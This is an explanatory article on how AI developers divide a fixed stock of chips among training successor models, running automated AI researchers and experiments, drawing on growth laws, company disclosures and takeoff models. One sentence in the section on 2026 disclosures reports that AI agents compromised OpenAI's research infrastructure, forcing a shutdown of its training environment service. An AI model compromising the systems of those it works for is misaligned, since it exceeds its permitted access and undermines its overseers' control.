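# Compute contention between training successor models and running automated AI researchers

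## What competes for a fixed stock of chips

Compute contention is the competition for a single AI developer's chips among training the next model, running copies of the current model as AI researchers, and running the experiments those researchers design. It matters most once AI systems do much of the research, because the AI researchers then use the same chips as training, and giving more chips to one leaves fewer for the other.

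A feedback loop underlies the contention. AI researchers improve AI software, which covers training algorithms, model architectures, data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Better software yields better or cheaper AI researchers, which improve the software further. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the case that the loop could accelerate with no new hardware, an outcome Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to one quantity, how much a given gain in one model's capability raises the capability of the next.

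Analysts of this loop usually hold the stock of chips constant, partly to answer an objection. Sceptics of very fast AI progress tend to argue that hardware will limit it, since AI cannot build chip factories quickly. That objection is much weaker if software alone can sustain an acceleration, so Forethought models progress without hardware growth. Cunningham and colleagues also start with fixed compute, then add the economic loop (better AI earns money, which buys more chips) as an extension. They expect that loop to be slower.

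The assumption that hardware stays fixed is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, which would add roughly a third during a three-month training run. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) notes that growing compute would drive progress on top of any gains from software, so assuming fixed hardware mostly underestimates progress. However, past software progress happened while researchers had more chips to experiment on every year, so returns measured over that period may be too high for a world where the number of chips stops growing. For that reason, Forethought cuts its best guess for the returns to research, the quantity r explained below, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

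### The budget and its hard cases

With the stock fixed, every hour of every chip goes to some use, and the uses add up:

$$T + K + E + O = H$$

Here $H$ is all the chip-time in the period, in chip-years for instance, and the other letters stand for its uses.

- $T$ is training compute, the chip-time spent producing or updating the weights (the learned numbers) of a model meant for use. It includes pretraining, the long phase in which a language model learns from a mass of text, and the post-training that follows.
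- $K$ is researcher compute, the chip-time spent running copies of a finished model that do AI research.
- $E$ is experiment compute, the chip-time spent on trial runs that test research ideas. When an AI researcher launches a trial run, the run counts here and the researcher's own reasoning counts under $K$.
- $O$ is everything else, chiefly serving customers and monitoring what the models do.

The training share, $s$, is $T/H$. Researcher compute is the newest of these categories and is already in use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning models writing code for OpenAI itself, had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share may still be small, and it cautioned that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own.

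Some workloads are hard to classify under these definitions. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference (running a model to produce output), so on the chip they look just like an automated AI researcher's work. They still belong under training, because their purpose is to update the weights. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) both count them as training.

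Rollouts also show why the budget is measured in chip-time rather than arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak arithmetic speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, and their appendix gives even lower figures. Two runs can therefore do very different amounts of calculation while making the same chips unavailable for other work for the same number of months.

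Synthetic data is harder to classify. A model writes text or worked solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and a later run trains on them. Dean guesses that in one such pipeline about one token (a word or piece of a word) in sixteen survived the filter. Generating this data doesn't change any weights, and published budgets classify it differently. Dean lists it separately, while Denain and Wu count it as general research and development, outside the final training run. For studying contention, it makes most sense to classify the chip-time by its purpose. It counts as training if it produces a successor's training set, and as an experiment if it produces a small batch to test whether a data recipe works.

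Before a large run, a developer trains much smaller models to choose settings and forecast the result. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its training compute. These pilot runs count as experiments because the developer keeps the forecast and doesn't put the weights to use. Denain and Wu, who are interested in commercial models, also exclude full-size models that are never released from final training. But if a developer keeps such a model in-house to do research, it is the successor the feedback loop needs, so its run counts as training.

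Under these conventions, $T$ covers more than "training" does in most published figures, and $E$ covers less than "experimental compute" does in some. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, use "experimental compute" for all research compute outside the final runs, including compute for synthetic data.

### Software efficiency and the growth law

Software efficiency, $A$, is how much capability a unit of physical compute yields, relative to a starting date. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. By their figures, matching the text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, so by this measure $A$ rose from 1 to 700.

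Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. For a training run with physical compute $T$ and software efficiency $A$, it is $A \times T$. A run of 100,000 chip-years at $A = 10$ should produce about as good a model as a run of a million chip-years using the methods of the starting date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an early use of the idea by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute.

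Multiplying algorithmic efficiency $A$ by training compute $T$ assumes that a software gain is worth the same at every scale, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic gains were larger in large runs. As an extreme case, they write capability as $\min(A, T) \times T$. Better algorithms then help only until $A$ reaches $T$, after which a developer with fixed training compute cannot increase capability, however good its researchers are. They also suggest a milder reading, in which researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because runs kept getting larger, and would have found others if compute had not grown. The simple product remains the usual assumption, but conclusions depend on it more when hardware is fixed than when it grows.

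The standard growth law, which economists first used for technology in general, describes how research raises $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the pace of progress, meaning how much software efficiency rises per unit of time. $R$ is the research input at that moment, a composite of researchers and their experiments, and $c$ is a constant that sets the units. $\lambda$ (lambda) is the parallel-research exponent. Doubling the research input doubles the pace if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$, because people or programs working at the same time duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With research input held constant, every doubling of $A$ divides its percentage growth rate by $2^{\beta}$.

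The two exponents combine into the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Forethought defines $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In their rough calibration, software efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, which puts $r$ at 1.

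That happens to be the threshold. Suppose AI does all the research, on fixed chips in fixed proportions, and software twice as good gives twice the research input. Then $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth law gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, $r$ is above 1 and each doubling in software comes sooner than the last. If $r$ is below 1, progress continues but slows.

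Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double software efficiency, so that the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes four, they need two months, and the pace stays constant. Starting from a one-month doubling and ignoring the parallel penalty ($\lambda = 1$), Forethought calculates that at $r = 0.7$ the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is still about a 30-fold improvement in under a year. At $r = 3$ the same formula gives 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

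Nobody knows whether $r$ for AI software is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and got wide ranges that extend from below 1 to above it. The threshold of 1 applies only once research is fully automated. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues multiply $r$ by how strongly research effort responds to capability and how strongly capability responds to software. Their back-of-the-envelope figures put the feedback loop below the self-sustaining level as of September 2026, but getting stronger.

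### What one training run displaces

Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Those copies can run only while nobody is using the same chips to train a successor.

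A hypothetical example, not taken from published results, illustrates the size of the trade-off. A developer has a million chips, each equivalent to an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre processor. That number is plausible because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. The example assumes that an AI researcher working at human speed occupies a fifth of a chip, and that a training run takes 40 percent of the developer's chips for three months.

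$$\frac{400{,}000 \text{ chips}}{0.2 \text{ chips per researcher}} = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ researchers}$$

Two million researchers for a quarter of a year is 500,000 researcher-years. That is the price of the run in research labour.

The figure is only as reliable as the estimate of a fifth of a chip per human-speed researcher, which comes from *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 blog post. In the post's scenario, a developer with 10 million H100s gives a fifth of them to AI researchers and runs 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 10 million copies at human speed on 2 million chips. The scenario assumes that algorithmic progress has already reduced the compute needed to run capable models. The first AI systems able to replace human researchers could need much more. Forethought allows that they might need thousands of seconds of computation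 to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case the training run would displace only hundreds of researchers.

Chips also differ in how well they suit the two jobs. Training is mostly limited by how fast a chip does arithmetic. Inference, as Dean explains, is mostly limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights and stored data about the conversation for every token it produces. Dean's hypothetical inference chip for 2027 equals 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in bandwidth, so its advantage over an H100 is twice as large for running AI researchers as for training. The number of researchers a chip can run also depends on how fast each one works. Dean calculates that a thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster setting produces about a fifteenth as much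 text in total.

The largest correction is that extra researchers add less and less, so losing half a million researcher-years slows progress much less than the head-count suggests. The same blog post assumes a parallel-research exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000, though both figures are judgements rather than measurements. Suppose the developer in the example keeps 1.5 million AI researchers at work during the run. Cancelling the run would raise that to 3.5 million, or 2.3 times as many, but software progress would be only 1.8 times as fast at an exponent of 0.7 and 1.3 times as fast at 0.3. With researchers already in the millions, 1.3 seems the safer guess, and the true figure could be lower because the added researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

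The growth law leaves out the benefit of training, since $R$ depends on researchers and experiments but not on $T$. Under that law, a developer who wanted only to raise $A$ as fast as possible would never train anything. But a higher $A$ is mostly knowledge of how to make a better model, and the chips keep running the old model until somebody trains its replacement. Forethought's toy model skips this step by assuming that every doubling of efficiency immediately puts twice as many researchers on the same hardware. Some gains, such as better prompting, do arrive that way, but many do not. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly learned a rival's methods would need a new training run of perhaps three months to use them.

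Research that never goes into a model is mostly unused, but training takes chips from the research that would have made the model better. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every month, the pace at which Forethought's examples begin. If a developer waits a month before training, the same run yields twice the effective compute, but the developer spends that month relying on its current automated researchers. Starting today takes chips from some of the research that would have produced the next doubling, and when the run finishes three months later, the model's training methods may already be almost three doublings out of date.

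## How AI companies divide their compute

Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their chips, so outsiders estimate it from company accounts, knowledge of individual models, and guesswork. Published estimates of the share used for training range from about a tenth to more than half, partly because definitions of training differ.

### Final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research-and-development (R&D) compute, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI. They spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on R&D compute in the twelve months studied, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion.

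The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, in which about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. For the Chinese companies the totals are firmer, because both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then worked out the training part from the models themselves. They took the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

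$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

A chip's peak speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves. For example, a hypothetical pretraining run of $10^{24}$ operations on H800s (Nvidia's version of the H100 for China) at 25 percent utilisation takes 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million across Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining utilisation (15 to 35 percent) and hourly price ($1.50 to $3). They used 50,000 random draws to carry this uncertainty through to their estimates. They matched spending to releases by assuming that companies pay for a model's compute about three months before releasing it.

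MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model. Training Hailuo 02, a video generator, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models the estimate drops to about 12 percent. That figure is too low because it leaves out Hailuo's training but keeps its research in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers computing services bought from others but not hardware it owns. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on training, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for the OLMo 3 family of models.

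The figures cover only released models, leaving out trial runs, synthetic data and full-size models that were never released. Some of this omitted compute belongs under training, and counting it would raise OpenAI's 10 percent share by an unknown amount. The total covers only R&D, so adding the chips that serve customers would lower the share.

Training could compete substantially with research even if the 10 percent figure is correct, because an annual average hides how concentrated training is. Dean pictured OpenAI's 2024 pretraining as a single four-month run on 100,000 H100s, in a year when the company had about 250,000 on average. That run would have used 13 percent of the year's chip-time, but 40 percent of the average stock while it lasted. It would also have occupied what was probably the only cluster with enough closely connected chips.

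A small share for training can also result from contention. A company that divides its compute well keeps moving chips until the last chip-hour is worth the same in every use. Moving an hour from research to training then loses as much value as it gains, whether training gets 10 percent of the chips or 60. In 2024, training competed mostly with experiments that human researchers designed. Automated AI researchers, which could use far more chips, took up hardly any of the compute.

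### The AI 2027 budget

Dean's supplement to the AI 2027 scenario has a budget for every use of compute at a leading company, with OpenAI as the model. Its shares of total compute, which sometimes miss 100 percent because of rounding, are these:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
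| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Average stock (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |

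The share of compute for training runs shrinks in 2027 because the company in the scenario starts no large pretraining runs that year and only continues post-training its big 2026 model. Synthetic data takes a somewhat larger share to supply this post-training. The share for experiments grows the most, since Dean expected chips for experiments to become the bottleneck once AI does much of the research labour. The share for running AI researchers stops at 6 percent because their labour is abundant by then, and running more of them would take chips from experiments. The share for customers falls because the company delays releasing its best models while it uses them to speed up its own research.

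Dean calls this part of the supplement "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the 2024 column supports that caution. Excluding customers and monitoring, Dean allocates 62 percent of that year's R&D compute to training runs and 6 percent to experiments, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that about 10 percent went to final runs. Definitions explain part of the gap, because Dean also counts work towards models that OpenAI had not released. But Dean's own examples, the pretraining run described above and 100,000 H100s doing reinforcement learning for two and a half months, add up to only about 22 percent of the year's chip-time, short of the 40 percent.

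The 4 percent figure for experiments is therefore probably much too low. If experiments were already one of the largest uses of compute in 2024, the rise to 35 percent is a smaller change than it appears in the table. The 6 percent ceiling on AI researchers doesn't depend on the 2024 figures, but it is based on a judgement about how research works rather than on measurement.

The shares also don't show how fast the total grows. Dean projects that the company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, so training goes from 100,000 chips to 3 million even as its share halves, and its chip count never falls from one period to the next. If the stock instead stayed at its 2026 level of 4 million chips, moving to the late-2027 shares would take 800,000 chips from training and 600,000 from customers, most of which would go to experiments.

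Actual budgets have been growing too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates leading developers' total compute, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. A developer that runs short can therefore try to rent more, although chips are scarce. In a July 2026 post on efficiency, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models grows faster than capacity. But no company has yet had to automate its research on a stock of chips that stayed fixed for a year, and no real budget shows how a company would divide such a stock.

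### What companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures on internal use of AI. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Both figures are at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Willison (2026) estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June, and guessed that it jumped after that when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

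Dean guessed that OpenAI's employees each used about 800,000 tokens a day in 2024. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, so $600 buys 20 million.

OpenAI also reported that agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026, but that by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Working time is only a rough guide to chip use, because an agent can spend hours waiting for a job to finish, and several agents on a small model may need less hardware than one agent on a large model.

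The dollar figures allow a rough, illustrative estimate of compute, though OpenAI did not publish one. If spending per researcher follows a log-normal curve, a common shape in which a few heavy users account for much of the total, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply an average of about $3,800 a day. A thousand researchers spending at that rate would use about $940 million of inference over 250 working days. In Dean's budget, the leading company spends $30 billion on compute in 2026, so $940 million would be about 3 percent of the total, close to the 4 percent Dean assigns to running AI researchers. This agreement is weak evidence because the curve and head-count are assumptions, the total is a forecast from 2025, and customer prices presumably exceed what the inference costs OpenAI. A few percent is a plausible order of magnitude, and the spending was rising steeply in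 August.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start of that period. OpenAI also tracked its agentic token use, which rose about 22-fold over the same six months.

According to the September report, OpenAI confined work on Astra to higher-security research environments on 7 August, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had held about a quarter of the chips. Other projects were therefore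 ready to use most of the freed hardware within a week, as one would expect if research teams were already short of chips.

Chips don't always move that easily. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. Reinforcement-learning compute dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Both episodes concern training and experiments, so neither shows how readily OpenAI would move chips between training a successor and running AI researchers.

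Anthropic has reported mostly on how much of its R&D work AI does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a September 2026 Anthropic post by Favaro and Wright on measuring the pace of AI development. By its measure, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's R&D work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. This is weak evidence of how much compute the AI systems used, because they could do a quarter of the work on 1 percent of the company's compute if small models handled it, or on 20 percent if large models ran day and night.

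A team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records, including data on training compute and staffing, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

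That makes it unlikely that Anthropic sped up simply by putting chips into training faster than before. It doesn't show how much compute the AI assistance needed, either to run the models doing the research or to run their experiments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### The unpublished split

The available figures don't show how a company's R&D spending divides among human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. For running AI researchers, Cunningham and colleagues wrote "No data available" in September 2026. Stock-market listing documents may not fill the gap. Denain and Wu call them their best source so far and hoped for more from the listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But even with the documents from MiniMax and Z.ai, they had to estimate the training part themselves.

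The split matters because spending shares indicate how much each input adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the most cost-effective mix of inputs, an input's share of R&D spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company buys 1 percent more of that input. For example, if running AI researchers takes 5 percent of the budget, running 1 percent more of them raises research effort by 0.05 percent.

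Better software also counts as extra AI researchers, since it makes each copy more useful. Multiplying two of the paper's estimates together, a 1 percent gain in software efficiency is worth about 1 to 2 percent more AI researchers. The strength of the feedback loop is then roughly

$$r \times S_K \times (1 \text{ to } 2)$$

where $S_K$ is the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers. The loop sustains itself when the product exceeds 1. At $r = 1$, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, $S_K$ would have to be at least about half, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would barely be enough. An older estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model, and experiments take much of the rest, so today's $S_K$ is almost certainly far below half.

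The calculation is only an illustration. One of its inputs comes from a 2023 study of older models, and the value of a better model could jump once AI can do a whole research project alone. But if a company published $S_K$ every quarter, outsiders could track how one of the main terms in the loop changes.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for detailed figures on experiment compute and research inference, over time and by research area. As an easier check on how well labour and compute substitute for each other, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A harder check is to run an experiment that gives teams randomly chosen amounts of researchers and compute.

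OpenAI must already have at least one of the numbers, because it could not have calculated a hundredfold rise in a share without knowing the share. It has also published an absolute compute figure for a different use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it tested the model's safeguards with automated attacks that used about 700,000 GPU-hours (in units of Nvidia's older A100 chip), or about 80 chip-years.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring such reporting, with standardised figures going to governments and outside auditors. They say the same three-way division of R&D spending is needed to estimate the returns to research. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

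## How takeoff models represent the division

Companies don't publish how they divide their chips, so anyone who forecasts how fast AI will speed up AI research has to decide how to handle the division. Forecasters usually use a takeoff model, a system of equations that describes the transition from AI that helps with some work to AI that can do nearly all of it. Some takeoff models leave the division out, some assume a share for each use, and some calculate the shares that maximise a goal such as research output. None of seven models published between 2023 and October 2026 calculates the best division of a fixed stock of chips among training, AI researchers and experiments.

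### One quantity for all research

Eth and Davidson use the growth law in the Forethought report that defines $r$, as do Davidson and Houlden in the follow-up on how quick and big an explosion would be. The law has a single research input and no term for training, so when research speeds up in these models, the better software goes straight into more research.

Leaving out the training share does less damage than one might expect, as long as the share stays constant. A short derivation, which neither report gives, shows why. Suppose training takes a share $s$ of the chips $H$, and the remaining chips do research in proportion to their number and to software efficiency, so that $R = (1-s)HA$. The growth law becomes

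$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,[(1-s)H]^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The training share $s$ affects only the constant multiplier, so the threshold for acceleration is the same at any $s$. It does affect speed. With 40 percent of the chips in training and $\lambda = 0.5$, software improves 0.77 times as fast as it would with no training, so every doubling takes 29 percent longer. A forecaster who estimates the starting speed from past progress has already included this slowdown, since companies were training models throughout that period.

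A more serious problem is that a single research input doesn't distinguish better researchers from more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If enough copies of an old model could do the work of a better one, a developer short of chips could skip training a successor and run more copies. If they can't, then beyond some point running more copies is no substitute for training a successor.

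### Shares set by assumption

The earliest of the seven is the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it, and got a median of about three years. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research, that share the world's labour, capital and computing power. In software research, chips for experiments play the role that machinery plays elsewhere. The model therefore includes training, AI researchers and experiments, but as shares of the world's compute instead of one company's.

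Davidson set the paths of the compute shares in advance. Once AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value. The fraction of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap, and the fraction running AIs on software research climbs quickly to about 20 percent. Davidson calls these "hacky assumptions" because the model doesn't represent what companies would gain from investing differently.

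The rising training share noticeably shortens the modelled takeoff. In Davidson's simplified version without AI automation, the largest run has to grow 10,000-fold in effective compute, and using a bigger share of the world's chips supplies a factor of 10. Crossing the gap takes about eight years, but would take about ten at the same pace if the share stayed constant. A 100-fold gap takes two or three years with a rising share and five with a constant one. A single developer with a fixed stock of chips has much less room to raise the share. In 2023, Davidson thought the world could raise the fraction of its chips in the largest run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, whereas a developer whose run already occupies 40 percent of its chips can raise that share only 2.5-fold.

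The cap on researcher compute matters less, because the supply of chips for running AIs rarely limits automation in the simulations. Davidson's central guess was that AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, would take $10^{36}$ operations to train with 2020 methods, and that a world able to train it could also run about ten trillion copies. There would be enough chips for that many copies only because training takes so much compute. If AGI took fewer than $10^{28}$ operations to train, Davidson notes, there might not be enough chips to run the copies needed to speed up research significantly.

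None of the seven parameters that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed is a compute share, but one is the limit on how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run. For example, a model with a tenth of the necessary training might match AGI if it had 100 times as long to think. Including this substitution made Davidson's best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier, so the rate at which researcher compute can replace training compute seems to matter more in this model than the compute shares.

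At each time step, Davidson's takeoff model recalculates the size of the largest training run by multiplying current software efficiency by the physical compute assigned to the run. A better algorithm therefore makes the largest AI model more capable immediately, with no time spent retraining it. Davidson lists the missing delays as a limitation and says that having to rerun months-long training might slow progress after AGI.

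The AI Futures Model follows one leading AI project rather than the whole world. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Experiments, AI researchers and training each get an assumed share of a compute supply that grows over time. The definition of the first milestone, an "automated coder," also includes a compute limit. The AI must be able to replace the project's human coders while using no more than 5 percent of the project's compute.

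The team's previous model treated labour as the only input to software progress, and adding experiment compute pushed its forecast for superhuman coding back by about a year. Late in the takeoff, further gains in coding help less and less because the project lacks the chips to test what its coders write. The model's fastest takeoffs usually come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment and so eases the shortage. In the median case, taste alone isn't enough to make each doubling of AI's boost to research faster than the last, and each takes 20 percent longer. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Correcting an error in January 2026 made the modelled takeoff a bit slower.

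Taste improves with effective compute, so here too a software gain takes effect without a new run.

A reader asked the team why it had assumed the shares instead of letting the simulated company choose the best ones. One of the developers replied that it was unclear what "optimal" should mean, and that the question seemed likely to affect the results less than other work. The best division depends on the goal. A company that wants the strongest possible model on a given date should do all its research first and all its training last, but a schedule of such deadlines seemed unnatural to the developer. Choosing the best division is also difficult in practice because a training run probably depends on the software available when it starts, so today's best choice depends on earlier ones.

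The developer suggested a simpler way to represent training, as a yearly average. The company's total chips are multiplied by the fraction in its main training cluster and by the fraction of the year the cluster spends training. The developer in the earlier example has a million chips and uses 40 percent of them for a three-month run, so its average is 100,000 chips. This average doesn't show how concentrated training is.

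The same developer proposed checking the other two shares by asking how many extra experiment chips would keep progress at the same speed if the project lost one chip that was running AI researchers. Under the best division the answer is always one, but the developer bet that it differs in the model. If that bet is right, the simulated company could speed up its research just by moving chips between researchers and experiments, and the model's takeoffs are somewhat too slow.

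Cunningham and colleagues use separate terms for training, researcher and experiment compute, and hold all three constant in their main model. AI researchers and experiments raise software efficiency. Software efficiency and training compute together determine capability, with no delay for retraining. In their extension with the economic loop, all three kinds of compute grow in proportion to economic output, so the split stays the same as total compute grows.

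The paper infers an input's importance from its share of spending. This assumes that companies choose well among the inputs to research, which do not include training. The paper notes that even if companies choose badly, the spending shares still show what they believe each input is worth.

Although the model doesn't choose a training share, its estimates can roughly indicate how useful one would be. By the paper's figures, doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raised productivity by about 9 percent over the past two years, based on a self-reported gain that they consider very likely an overestimate.

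As an illustration that isn't in the paper, suppose a developer using 40 percent of its chips for training halves the training run. The successor scores 4.5 points lower, which at 9 percent per point makes research about a third less productive. The freed chips raise the share of compute available for research from 60 to 80 percent, a gain of at most a third. Overall, research slows by about 10 percent. At 6 percent per point, research could instead be slightly faster, so existing estimates are too imprecise to determine whether a developer should train more or less.

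### Allocations chosen to maximise something

Tadepalli models a developer that assigns its human researchers and chips to tasks to maximise total research output, but counts only the compute used to run AI researchers. Research consists of many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only humans can. Because the tasks complement each other, neglecting one makes work on all the others less productive.

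AI progress then has two effects. Efficiency gains let each chip do more research on tasks that AI can already do, and capability gains let AI take over tasks from humans. Tadepalli derives a separate return for each:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises the research output of a chip by $\eta$ percent and shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by $\mu$ percent. The elasticity $\sigma$, calibrated at 0.61, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At that value, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the maximum research output with unlimited chips about sixfold.

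An explosion occurs only if both returns exceed 1. Without enough capability growth, the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck, and without enough efficiency growth, the developer has to spread the same chips over a growing list of tasks. Tadepalli's point estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty around both. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations.

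Neither condition depends on the number of chips, so a developer that permanently reserves 40 percent for training faces the same thresholds as one that reserves none. A changing share does matter, because an efficiency return of 1.07 leaves almost no margin. If the developer moved about 4.4 percent of the AI researchers' chips to training each time the researchers became twice as efficient, that would be enough to bring the efficiency return down to 1. Tadepalli doesn't make this calculation.

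The treatment of capability may matter more, because the equations let AI take on new research tasks as soon as the underlying technology improves. In practice, AI systems gain new abilities largely through training, which uses chips that the model doesn't count. Tadepalli states that the model can't be used to determine when a shortage of training or experiment compute would prevent an explosion, and leaves the question of how to divide compute among all its uses to future research. The 49 percent is therefore the chance of an explosion if neither shortage prevents it.

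The only one of the seven that chooses how much compute to spend on training is *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy. Its two central equations for this purpose are

$$D(t) + \int_0^1 C_{I,i}(t)\,di \le C(t), \qquad \frac{dC_T}{dt} = D(t).$$

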